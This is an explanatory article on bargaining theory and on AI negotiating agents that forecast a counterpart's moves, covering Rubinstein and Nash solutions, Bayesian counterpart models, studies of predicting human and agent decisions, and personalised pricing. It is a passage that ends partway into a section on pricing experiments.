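# Fair bargaining when one side can predict the other's next move

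## What bargaining is, and what one side may predict

Two parties bargain when a deal would leave both better off but they have yet to agree on its terms. Employers and unions bargain over wages, states over trade, and buyers and sellers over the price of a car. One of the parties may now be an AI agent, a program that exchanges messages and makes offers on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. The agent may also have a forecast of how its counterpart, the person it is bargaining with, will respond.

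Suppose a person haggles over a used car with a dealer's AI agent. The dealer would accept no less than $6,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $9,000. These figures are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. Any price between them suits both, so the bargaining range runs from $6,000 to $9,000. The surplus, meaning the total gain from the deal, is the difference, $3,000. The price determines how the two sides split the surplus but doesn't change its size. At $7,500, each side gains $1,500. At $8,900, the dealer gains $2,900 and the buyer gains $100, which is still better for the buyer than no deal.

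Each party knows its own figure and has good reason to keep it secret. Each may also have an outside option, which is what it can get elsewhere if the talks fail. If another dealer will sell the buyer an equally good car for 8,500, the buyer won't pay more than that here, so the top of the bargaining range falls to 8,500.

Customers already haggle with AI agents, sometimes without knowing it. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) describes how Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, texted with "Quinn" at BMW Toronto about selling a 2021 X3 back to the dealership. Quinn offered 27,162.79 dollars, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. He countered with 28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. An employee then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot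 and the offer was a mistake, since the dealership valued the car at closer to 20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer only after CBC News got in touch. Its sales manager said the agent had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealership should pay. A loan balance is a useful clue to what a seller hopes to get, but the agent offered the full amount instead of using it to bargain for a lower price.

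### Three ways to settle the price

The simplest procedure is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which one side names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* that a negotiation with only one offer is an instance of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the dealer makes the offer and knows the buyer's limit, and the buyer cares only about money, the dealer should ask for 8,999, because the buyer will prefer a gain of one dollar to no gain. If the buyer makes the offer and knows the dealer's limit, the same reasoning gives 6,001. In theory, then, a side that makes the final offer and knows the other's limit can gain almost the whole 3,000. With real people it usually gains much less,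 because they turn down lopsided offers.

Most haggling goes back and forth instead. One side proposes, the other accepts or makes a counteroffer, and so on until somebody agrees or gives up. What pushes the parties towards agreement is that delay costs them something. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two fully rational players would divide a pie of size 1 under these rules. Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives one round later, and let d2 be the other player's. Exactly one division is then a perfect equilibrium, meaning that at no point in the talks could either player do better by switching to another strategy. The first proposer's share is

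(1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

Suppose the dealer's agent makes the first offer and a gain keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next for both sides. The dealer's share is then about 0.526, which puts the price at about $7,579. Going first earns the dealer the $79 above the even split, but this advantage nearly disappears when gains lose little value between rounds. At 99%, the price is about $7,508. Differences in patience affect the price more. If the dealer's gain keeps 95% of its value per round and the buyer's keeps only 90%, the price rises to about $8,069. If the two figures are reversed, it falls to about $7,034.

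Rubinstein also solved the case in which each round costs each player a fixed sum. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it takes the entire pie. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost. Suppose each message costs the dealer's agent one cent and the buyer 20 dollars' worth of lost time that evening. The dealer then takes all 3,000 dollars when its agent opens, and all but a cent when the buyer does. It is hard to believe that people bargain this way, because closing a gap of a few dollars in costs would shift thousands. But the advantage of having the lower cost still matters, since a program's time costs very little.

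Nash had earlier taken a quite different approach. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, ignored the sequence of offers and asked which agreement would satisfy a few reasonable conditions:

- No other available agreement is better for both parties.
- If the situation is symmetric, the parties gain equally. This is how Nash expressed the assumption that they have equal bargaining skill.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not alter their choice.

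Only one agreement meets all three conditions, and it is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Economists call it the Nash bargaining solution. For the car, with a price of p, the product is

(9,000 − p) × (p − 6,000)

The product of the two sides' gains is 290,000 at a price of 8,900, 2,000,000 at 8,000, and 2,250,000 at 7,500. That last figure is the maximum, so the solution is 7,500, and the parties split the surplus evenly. Nash shows that both sides always end up with the same money profit when money is a fair measure of what each side gains. It is not a fair measure for a buyer whose savings run out at 8,800. The last few hundred dollars hurt that buyer more than the first few, so an equal split in money is no longer an equal split in what the parties care about.

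Rubinstein's price also approaches 7,500 as the wait between offers shrinks, provided the players are equally patient. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gets an even split from the risk that talks collapse, because whoever stands to receive the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. These results make 7,500 a natural baseline for measuring how far a forecast moves the price, though they don't prove that it is the just price.

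The models differ in how they treat outside options. In the earlier example, the rival dealer asks 8,500, so the buyer would gain 500 by going there. One could treat that 500 as the buyer's fallback in Nash's formula and split the remaining 2,500 evenly, for a price of 7,250. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) calls this sort of treatment naive. A strategic analysis, which follows the moves the parties would actually make, predicts that an outside option is irrelevant unless someone would use it. A buyer who can expect to gain 1,500 from the first dealer would not leave for 500, so the price stays at 7,500. If the rival asked 7,000, the buyer would leave unless the first dealer matched that price. The strategic prediction did well in the paper's experiment.

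Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader experiment in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varying the discount factors, the outside options, the chance of a breakdown and the order of moves together. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted part of the surplus. Those without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and those with one seemed to expect this. Yet behaviour did tend to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference. So the theory is decent at predicting which way a change will push the price but poor at predicting what a given person will do, which leaves plenty of room for forecasts based on data to do better.

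Nash assumed two equally able bargainers who each know exactly what the other wants. Baarslag and colleagues observe that players in a model like Rubinstein's do not need to study their counterpart, because perfect rationality lets them work out the right strategy by analysis alone. These assumptions rule out the case of a dealer's agent that can read a buyer who cannot read the dealer.

### What there is to predict

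An agent may try to predict its counterpart's preferences, reservation value, or next move. In practice, it can predict one of these correctly without predicting the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

A person's wants are which things matter to them and how much. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. Jack's pen is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill, while Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In the Nash solution both objects change hands, along with several others, but somebody who did not know these valuations could easily miss the trade. Similarly, if a car dealer's agent learns that the buyer dreads repair bills, it can add a warranty that costs the dealer 200 and is worth 600 to the buyer, which increases the surplus by 400. A model of the other side can therefore benefit both sides, and some of the software that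 Baarslag and colleagues survey uses such models to raise the parties' joint gain. They also note that people still hide their wants because the other side may exploit what it learns. An agent that knows how badly the buyer wants the warranty can offer it at 250, which leaves the buyer most of the gain, or at 590, which leaves the buyer almost none.

The reservation value is a single number, here 9,000, that marks the end of the bargaining range. It doesn't describe how the buyer will behave within that range. It is also hard to learn, because no one can tell from a sale at 8,200 whether the buyer would have gone to 8,300.

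The next move is whether the buyer will accept the current offer and, if not, what the buyer will propose instead. Suppose a car is worth 9,000 dollars to a buyer, and the dealer offers it for 8,900. The buyer would be 100 dollars better off accepting, but resents that the dealer is keeping nearly all the gain from the sale, and walks out. An agent that knew only the 9,000 figure would have made this offer and lost the sale.

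When a buyer refuses 8,900 out of resentment, the refusal is better described as a reaction than as a lower reservation value, because it depends on the tone of the last few messages. The same buyer might have paid 8,900 without complaint if it had been the sticker price at a dealership that never haggles. A buyer may also refuse 7,800, a price well inside the range, because the dealer has already come down by 300 twice and the buyer expects a third cut. Another may accept 8,400 at once because their old car died that morning.

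Unlike reservation values, moves can be observed. Every past negotiation contains a series of offers and responses, so a software agent can learn from records to forecast the next move, and can do so fairly well without knowing why people act as they do.

### Prediction and other advantages

A party can do well at bargaining without predicting anything. The dealer may know more about cars, such as what this model sells for at this mileage. The dealer may also argue better and persuade the buyer that the car is worth 9,300, which changes the buyer's reservation value instead of estimating it. Or the dealer may be more patient, which in Rubinstein's model was enough to raise the price from 7,579 to 8,069 between players who understood each other completely. The buyer can reduce these advantages by looking up the going price, bringing a friend who knows engines, and starting to shop before the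 old car breaks down. But the dealer's agent could still have a good idea of whether this buyer will accept 8,400 tonight.

The difference is easy to miss in real products. CarEdge, an American company, runs an AI agent that negotiates with dealers for car buyers. Its chief executive told Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, that the agent saves users over 1,000 dollars on average. The agent draws on six years of pricing data, which is mostly general knowledge, and it does not tire. In one case it traded 13 messages with a dealer over a Honda Accord and got 1,280 dollars off. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* cites research by a team at Indiana, Cornell and Leuphana, who found that car buyers will pay roughly 1,100 dollars more just to avoid haggling, which is about what the agent saves. Most of the saving could therefore come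 from having somebody willing to haggle at all, and the company's figures don't separate that from any benefit of prediction.

Salespeople have always sized up their customers, and a good one does it within minutes. But what a salesperson learns stays with that person and can be used on only one customer at a time. Software can store records of a very large number of past bargains and apply them to each new person at almost no cost.

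In 2026, CarEdge reported more than 137,000 negotiation sessions and over a million messages to dealers, according to Canadian Auto Dealer, though nobody has audited those numbers. Smith notes that the people these agents bargain for buy a car every three to five years.

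## How an agent forecasts its counterpart's next move

A dealer's agent forecasts a buyer's next move using records of past negotiations, mostly with other people, and the offers and accompanying messages so far in the current one. It uses this data to build a counterpart model, an estimate of this buyer's preferences, limit and habits. The agent then uses the model to produce a next-move forecast, which is either a probability, such as a 64% chance that the buyer accepts $7,500, or a predicted value, such as a counteroffer of $7,375.

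Two decades of research on negotiating programs produced many models of a counterpart, but Baarslag and colleagues found that these were designed to learn only four things: which offers the counterpart will accept, its deadline, its preferences, and how it chooses its own offers. Two programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while two people may exchange ten. An agent negotiating with a person therefore sees little of that person's behaviour and has to rely on what it knows about other people.

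One classical method fits a curve to the counterpart's offers. Suppose the buyer offers $6,500, then $7,000, then $7,250. The second increase is half the first, so the agent predicts $7,375 next and expects the offers to level off near $7,500. Many programs then treat that level as the buyer's reservation value, assuming that people stop conceding when they are close to their limit. If the buyer would pay up to $9,000, this estimate is $1,500 too low, even if the forecast of the next offer is exactly right.

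Another method estimates the chance of acceptance directly, without first estimating the counterpart's limit. In one design the survey describes, a seller makes a single offer in each of many negotiations. The seller finds prices that buyers always or never accept, tests some prices in between, and interpolates the chance of acceptance for the rest. For deals with several issues, another group used a pooled database of negotiations with people and assumed that anyone who proposes a deal would also accept it.

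### Updating on a refusal

The oldest and most popular way to estimate a reservation value uses Bayes' rule, which tells the agent how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(type | refusal) = P(refusal | type) × P(type) / P(refusal)

Suppose the dealer's agent considers only two types of buyer. A flexible buyer would pay up to $9,000 and a tight buyer up to $8,000. Past sales suggest that 60% of buyers are flexible. The agent asks for $7,800 and the buyer refuses. In the dealer's records, flexible buyers refuse this price 30% of the time, hoping for a better one, and tight buyers refuse it 80% of the time.

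| Type | Before the refusal | Chance of refusing $7,800 | Product | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Tight | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The two products add up to 0.50, the overall chance of a refusal. Dividing each product by 0.50 gives the last column. The agent's average estimate of the buyer's limit falls from $8,600 to $8,360.

To forecast the next move, the agent also needs to know how likely each type of buyer is to accept the next price. If flexible buyers accept $7,500 90% of the time and tight buyers 50% of the time, the chance that this buyer accepts is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.5, or about 64%. It was 74% before the earlier refusal. If the buyer turns down $7,500 as well, the chance that the buyer is flexible drops to about 10%. The agent can't tell from this calculation whether a buyer is unable to pay more or just stubborn.

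All of this depends on the two probabilities, 30% and 80%. Baarslag and colleagues note that such probabilities can be hard to determine, and that the number of types grows very quickly when a deal has several issues. Ten possible attitudes to each of price, warranty and delivery date make a thousand types of buyer. The refusal probably also came with a sentence or two of explanation, which a table of refusal rates leaves out.

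### Beliefs from a conversation

In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) used a language model to fill this gap. Their data come from CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 dialogues in which two people playing campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player privately ranks the three items, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. The counterpart's ranking is therefore one of only six.

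At each turn, a language model scores how well the conversation so far fits each ranking, and a separate step uses Bayes' rule to turn the scores into six probabilities. The system then works out what every possible division would be worth to both sides and chooses its move. Cui and Lin next used about 10,000 examples of this system's output to train a single model to reproduce its results, a method called distillation. The trained model writes out the six probabilities as text before writing its own move.

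They measured the quality of the probabilities with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each ranking's stated probability and the truth (1 for the right ranking, 0 for the others) and averages over the six rankings. Lower is better, and giving every ranking an equal chance scores 0.139. On 1,054 turns from 150 dialogues held out of training, the full system scored 0.085 and the distilled model 0.114. The researchers also tested a model almost nine times larger, which they only prompted, five times per prediction, counting its answers as votes. It scored 0.194, worse than giving every ranking an equal chance, because its votes too often gave a high probability to a wrong ranking.

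The distilled model was overconfident too. The ranking it rated most likely was right on 52% of turns, against 17% for a random guess, but its average confidence was about 73%. When Cui and Lin had the full system score only the newest message at each turn and multiplied the results together, as in the textbook calculation above, the probabilities were, at every setting they tried, worse than giving every ranking equal probability. The system did well only when the language model reread the whole conversation each time, so the language model itself combined most of the evidence.

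Cui and Lin then overwrote the distilled model's stated probabilities just before it chose a move. Inserting the correct ranking changed the move on 1.5% of turns, and inserting a wrong one changed it on 1.8%. The stated probabilities contain information about the counterpart but barely influence what the agent does, which makes it harder to audit the agent by reading them.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar program

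The problem is simple when there are only six rankings. In a more realistic case, an agent meets a counterpart it has never seen and has no list of types. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies this case with programs as counterparts, so its results apply only indirectly to people.

The study used two games from GLEE, a collection of economic games that players conduct partly in free text. The bargaining game follows Rubinstein's model, and in the negotiation game a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item. The training data came from a tournament in which 13 language models played more than 60,000 games. The test data came from a student hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams submitted 91 versions of their agents. All teams had to use the same small family of Google models,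 so their agents differed in their instructions, control logic and fallback rules.

For each of the 91 target agents, the forecaster received K of its earlier games, with K running from 0 to 16. It then had to predict whether the target would accept the current offer, and what the target would offer next. The procedure had four steps:

1. Turn each decision into a row of a table, with columns for the round, the current offer, previous offers and responses, and a compressed summary of the messages.
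2. Give the same situation to a small language model, which the researchers call the Observer, with a prompt that stops exactly where the decision should come. Throw away its answer and keep its hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed internally at that point. Add this to the row.
3. Mark which agent made each decision, so that the forecaster can learn how this target differs from the rest.
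4. Give a tabular predictor up to 3,000 rows from the 13 source agents, plus the rows from the target's K games, and have it fill in the missing decision.

The Observer has only one to two billion parameters and receives no further training. The tabular predictor, TabPFN, does not need retraining for a new target either. It takes the labelled rows as input and uses them to predict the label of the unlabelled row.

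The researchers scored the yes-or-no forecasts by AUC, the probability that the forecaster gave a higher score to a randomly chosen offer that the target accepted than to a randomly chosen offer that it refused. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. In bargaining, the best version scored about 0.67 with no earlier games from the target and 0.83 with 16. In price negotiation, the best version scored 0.81 with no earlier games and 0.85 with 16. Earlier games helped less in price negotiation because the prices and valuations already determine much of the answer. For a car dealer who meets each buyer once, the scores with no earlier games are the relevant ones.

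With 16 earlier games, the Observer raised AUC modestly, by 0.04 to 0.05, in both games. In bargaining over $10,000, it also reduced the typical error in predicting the next offer from $552 to $473. It made no clear difference to offer predictions in price negotiation, where the history of offers was already a good predictor.

Shapira and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model than the Observer, read the earlier games and predict what would happen next. With 16 earlier games, it scored 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in negotiation, compared with 0.83 and 0.85 for the full method. With no earlier games, it scored 0.49 in negotiation, about the same as a coin toss. Its predictions of the next bargaining offer were typically worse than always guessing the average.

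The researchers describe several limits of prompting a model for a forecast. The model has to put everything into one answer and can't easily combine a few games from the target with thousands of decisions by other agents. Writing a number one token at a time also tends to produce a poorly calibrated estimate. Finally, the model's hidden state seems to hold information that doesn't reach the answer. Adding the Observer's own probability of acceptance to the game data raised bargaining AUC from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding its hidden state instead raised AUC to 0.793.

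The comparison puts the large model at a slight disadvantage, because it was not given the 3,000 source decisions and the researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. In a small pilot with reasoning switched on, covering five targets per game, it about matched the full method in bargaining at K = 8 (0.860 against 0.857) and beat it in negotiation at K = 0 (0.700 against 0.623). But it did worse than the full method at K = 16 in both games. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old and cheap model by the standards of late 2026. The comparison is good evidence that a large set of labelled decisions is useful, but weaker evidence that direct prompting will continue to do worse.

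### Forecasting people

A program that runs the same code every time may well be easier to forecast than a person. The same three researchers also tested forecasts of human decisions in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared how well 120 pairs of language models predicted 10,050 choices that people had made in games. Each pair consisted of a developer's base model and its aligned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of.

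Fewer than a third of the 10,050 choices involve haggling, with 1,788 from GLEE's bargaining game and 1,182 from its price negotiation. In these two games, people played through a website against a language model that appeared under a name such as Alice, and nobody told them it was a machine. Another 3,180 choices come from a game in which a seller tries to talk a buyer into purchases, and 3,900 come from repeated two-choice games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

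The researchers gave each model the rules and the conversation up to the moment of decision, and recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" as the next word. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. A correlation of 0 means the forecast is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. In the 235 comparisons where at least one model of the pair passed a minimum standard, the base model predicted better 213 times. It did so in 75 of 79 comparisons in bargaining and 25 of 26 in price negotiation. Changing the prompt, such as by asking the model to act as a selfish player or to predict what a human would do, made almost no difference.

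A high win rate does not make the winners good forecasters. These are some of the correlations with people's actual decisions:

| Model | Bargaining: base | Bargaining: aligned | Negotiation: base | Negotiation: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
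| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The best base models reached correlations of about 0.45 in bargaining and 0.42 in negotiation, while most aligned models were close to 0. If people accept half of all offers and the forecasts are split evenly between yes and no, a correlation of 0.45 means being right about 72 or 73 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That is useful to a firm that makes thousands of offers, but its forecast for any one buyer could easily be wrong. In negotiation, 94 of the 120 pairs were left out of the comparison, mostly because neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

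These models had no training on the game data and no record of the particular person, so 0.45 is not an upper limit. The study also covers only models with public weights, since developers of closed models do not release the base versions.

Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment hurts prediction because it teaches a model what people approve of, while real bargainers bluff, hold grudges and answer a stingy offer with another. The results by round fit this explanation. In the first round, before grudges can form, aligned models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining and by 39 to 33 in negotiation, though the second margin is small enough to be chance. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining and by 56 to 1 in negotiation.

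Aligned models also won on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28, and on games that people play only once, by 57 to 14. The last result deserves some suspicion because the paper lists every model's correlation with people's choices in the one-shot games as between −0.13 and 0.16, which means that none of the models predicted those choices well. The first rounds and the lotteries, where correlations reached 0.8, are better support for the explanation.

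### Words and past behaviour

None of these forecasts used a person's own track record. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, tested what such a record adds. Forty-two students at a Chinese university each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with five AI agents, for six rounds per agent. In every round both sides could talk and then chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got none. The players don't haggle over a price, but as in bargaining, they have a reason to mislead the other side about what they'll do.

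Eight language models then forecast the recorded choices. Their average AUC was 0.80 when they were given only the two players' earlier decisions, 0.70 when given only the conversations, and 0.79 when given both. Adding the conversations to the earlier decisions brought no detectable improvement.

Adding the round's conversation to the game's earlier decisions left the models' overall accuracy about the same, because the models took people at their word. Of people's announcements about what they would do in the current round, 96% were promises to cooperate, and people broke 28% of those promises. The conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% where people did as they had said, but cut it from 65% to 17% where they did not. A forecaster with this weakness would presumably also believe a car buyer who says that 7,500 is the absolute limit.

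Zhang and colleagues looked at rounds in which people announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game. People followed through 40% of the time, but the models predicted 69%. When the researchers added a list of what each person had said and then done in every earlier round, the models' prediction fell to 40%. There were only 53 such rounds, so the exact match is partly luck, but the result suggests that a firm with records of its repeat customers' past statements and actions could judge quite accurately how likely they are to be bluffing.

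All eight of these forecasters were aligned models, which seems to conflict with the near-zero correlations above. The type of game probably explains much of the difference. In the repeated two-choice games that Shapira and colleagues studied, many aligned models reached correlations of 0.3 or 0.4, because a person's last few choices are a good guide to the next one. There is less of a pattern to go on when a person decides for the first time whether to take $7,800.

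### What a different offer would cause

Almost all the scores so far measure how well a forecaster predicts what happened after the moves players chose. But an agent deciding what to offer needs to predict how the same buyer would respond to an offer of 7,800 and to one of 7,500.

Suppose a dealership has had 200 buyers. Half were keen, and 80% of them signed. The other half were lukewarm, and 30% of them signed. Discounts made no difference to either rate. The salespeople liked to close with a small gift, so they gave a discount to 80 of the keen buyers and only 20 of the lukewarm ones. Of the 100 buyers with a discount, 70 signed (64 keen and 6 lukewarm). Of the 100 without one, 40 signed (16 keen and 24 lukewarm).

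If the records don't include how keen each buyer was, a forecaster will learn that a sale has a 70% chance with a discount and a 40% chance without one. Its predictions will stay correct as long as the salespeople keep offering discounts as they did before. But an agent that uses those predictions to choose its offers will give everyone a discount and gain nothing, because 55% of buyers would have signed with or without one.

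In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) distinguish P(Y | h, a) from P(Y | h, do(a)), where Y is the person's response, h is the history of the interaction and a is the next move. The first is the probability of a response when the move is observed, and the second is its probability when someone sets the move. The two are equal if the history contains everything that influenced both the choice of move and the response, and the records include enough examples of each move. The surest way to find out whether they are equal is to assign moves at random.

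Researchers have rarely tested forecasts of how a real person will respond to a chosen action. Jiang and Wang reviewed 113 works on predicting or modelling other agents, published between 1999 and 2026. In 9 of them, the main evaluation measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or the experimenter had selected. Only 2 of those compared the response with a proper forecast, one in computer tutoring and the other in people's trust in robots. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found no such test. They acknowledge that their search may have missed some studies and that they widened their inclusion rule after assembling the sample.

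The experiment by Zhang and colleagues hints at how large the gap could be. Each student faced all five agents in random order, so differences in how students treated the agents came from the agents, not from differences between students. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with the agent told to be agreeable and 55% with the one told to be extraverted. The models forecast 65% and 63%. They ranked decisions well with every agent but missed most of the effect that changing the agent had on cooperation.

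Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation experiment but haven't run it. At one point in a conversation, the system would send one of two fixed messages, chosen by a coin toss. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the existing offer with a justification. Before the toss, a forecaster would record the probability that the person accepts after each message. To pass, the forecaster would have to beat both one that uses only the conversation and one that uses only each message's average success rate.

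Even a passing result would cover only the counterpart's next response, and an agent also has to make good choices throughout the rest of the negotiation. In the tutoring study, the model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a teaching policy that earned a lower reward.

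## How a forecast changes the price and the number of deals

Suppose a dealer's agent makes one final offer to each buyer it meets. A higher price earns more from every sale but leads more buyers to refuse. If c is the dealer's cost, meaning the least it would accept, then a price of p earns the dealer an average gain per buyer met of

(p − c) × P(buyer accepts p)

The agent should choose the price that maximizes this product. The probability has to describe what buyers would do if the agent set that price. Past sales may not reveal this, as the discount example showed.

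Suppose the dealer's cost is $6,000, buyers' reservation values are spread evenly from $6,000 to $10,000, and, for now, buyers accept any price up to their reservation value. The chance that a buyer accepts a price p is then (10,000 − p) / 4,000. The dealer gains an average of $750 per buyer met at either $7,000, which 75% of buyers accept, or $9,000, which 25% accept. The best price is $8,000, which half of buyers accept, for an average gain of $1,000. Asking one dollar more would add 50 cents per buyer met, since half of buyers would pay the extra dollar. It would also lose a $2,000 gain from one buyer in 4,000, which is 50 cents per buyer met.

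The general version of this balance is

p = c + (1 − F(p)) / f(p)

where F(p) is the share of buyers whose value is below p, and f(p) is how densely buyers' values cluster around p. Foster and Ødegaard (2026), in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, applied this condition to about 65,800 online used-car auctions. They trained a language model to read a listing and forecast how high bidders' values would run, then worked out the best reserve price, the lowest winning bid the seller should accept. By their estimate, lowering reserves that were too high would have turned $266.7 million of bids into automatic sales, and raising reserves that were too low would have lost $101.0 million. The net gain is 14.6% of revenue. It comes from a simulation on past auctions, and revenue overstates the benefit, because a seller who turns down a bid still has the car. This forecast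 is about the car and says nothing about the individual bidder. Even so, it mostly pays off by closing more deals.

### From a rough forecast to a perfect one

The table shows what happens if, before naming a price, the agent learns which half of the range each buyer's value lies in, which quarter it lies in, or the exact value. The gains are averages over all buyers met, including those who don't buy.

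| What the agent knows | Prices | Buyers who buy | Dealer's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | $8,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $500 |
| Which half | $7,000 or $8,000 | 75% | $1,250 | $625 |
| Which quarter | $6,500, $7,000, $8,000 or $9,000 | 87.5% | $1,563 | $406 |
| The exact value | The buyer's own value | 100% | $2,000 | $0 |

When the agent knows which half a buyer is in, both sides gain. Buyers in the upper half still pay $8,000. Those in the lower half are offered $7,000, and half of them accept. Nobody is worse off, and a quarter of all buyers get a car they would not have bought otherwise. When the agent knows which quarter a buyer is in, a few more deals close at the bottom, but the agent can also charge the top quarter $9,000, and buyers' average gain falls below what it was with no forecast. With a perfect forecast, the agent closes every worthwhile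 deal at a price that leaves the buyer no gain.

The buyers' gain also depends on where the groups are divided. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies the same evenly spread market and makes each group half as wide as the one above it. For the car, the groups would run from $8,000 to $10,000, from $7,000 to $8,000, from $6,500 to $7,000, and so on. The dealer's best price is the bottom of each group's range, so everybody buys. The dealer averages $1,333 and the buyers average $667, which is more than the buyers get in any row of the table. In that model, though, the buyers sort themselves by choosing what to reveal.

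The result in the last row can occur without clever forecasting if the buyer's side reveals its limit. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations, a careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available surplus on average. When the researchers added one sentence stating its reservation value and left its strategy unchanged, every agreement was at exactly that value and the agent's share fell to zero. An agent may also reveal its principal's limit indirectly. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that what a shopping agent writes to a seller depends on how its principal described themselves to it, so the conversation is a new source of data on what that person would pay.

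Buyers who resent lopsided offers keep more than the last row shows. If a buyer with a limit of $9,000 walks out at any price above $8,400, an agent that perfectly forecasts the buyer's next move would ask for $8,400. The buyer would then keep $600 that a buyer willing to pay the full $9,000 would lose.

### Which divisions are possible

The table covers four ways of grouping buyers, and there are endlessly many others. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out what all of them can produce when a single seller names the price. Three limits are easy to see:

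- Buyers can't lose on average, because nobody pays more than the car is worth to them.
- The seller can't gain less than it would with no forecast, because it could ignore the forecast.
- The two gains can't add up to more than the surplus from closing every worthwhile deal.

Their theorem is that any division within these limits is possible if buyers are sorted into groups in the right way. In the car example, the dealer gains at least $1,000 on average, and the two sides' average gains total at most $2,000. Buyers could therefore gain anywhere from nothing to $1,000 on average, compared with $500 when there is no forecast.

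A seller can learn more about its buyers and earn no more from it, while the buyers end up better off. Take 100 buyers, of whom 40 would pay $7,000 for a car and 60 would pay $8,000, with the cost still at $6,000. A single price of $7,000 earns the dealer $100,000 and a price of $8,000 earns $120,000, so it charges $8,000 and the buyers gain nothing. Suppose somebody then sorts the buyers into two groups for the dealer. The first has all 40 of the lower-value buyers and 40 of the others. The dealer earns $80,000 from this group at either price, and if it picks $7,000, the 40 higher-value buyers gain $1,000 each. The remaining 20 buyers pay $8,000. The dealer's total is still $120,000, but all 100 buyers get a car and together they are $40,000 better off.

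This result depends on how the dealer breaks the tie in the first group. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) notes that when buyers are sorted this way, they gain the most if the seller prefers the lower price and nothing if it prefers the highest. Moving one higher-value buyer out of the first group removes the tie, because the dealer then earns $79,000 at the lower price and $78,000 at the higher one.

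The more serious difficulty is that a dealer's own agent has no reason to sort buyers this way. The grouping works by hiding information, because it randomly puts people with the same value into different groups. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company might do this if it held the data and wanted to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators, whereas a company selling the data to sellers would want to sell as much as possible. An agent working for the dealer would use everything it knows, which would move the outcome towards the last row of the table.

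In *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, Tekdir (2026) showed that buyers' average gain cannot exceed about 37% (1/e) of the largest gain any one deal could create, however buyers' values are distributed. If no buyer values the car at more than $4,000 above cost, buyers gain at most about $1,472 on average.

### Personalised prices in practice

The theorem allows forecasts to help or hurt buyers, so experiments are needed to find out what happens in a given market. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) ran two experiments at ZipRecruiter, an American website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The customers were small firms that saw a price on a screen and accepted or declined it without haggling.

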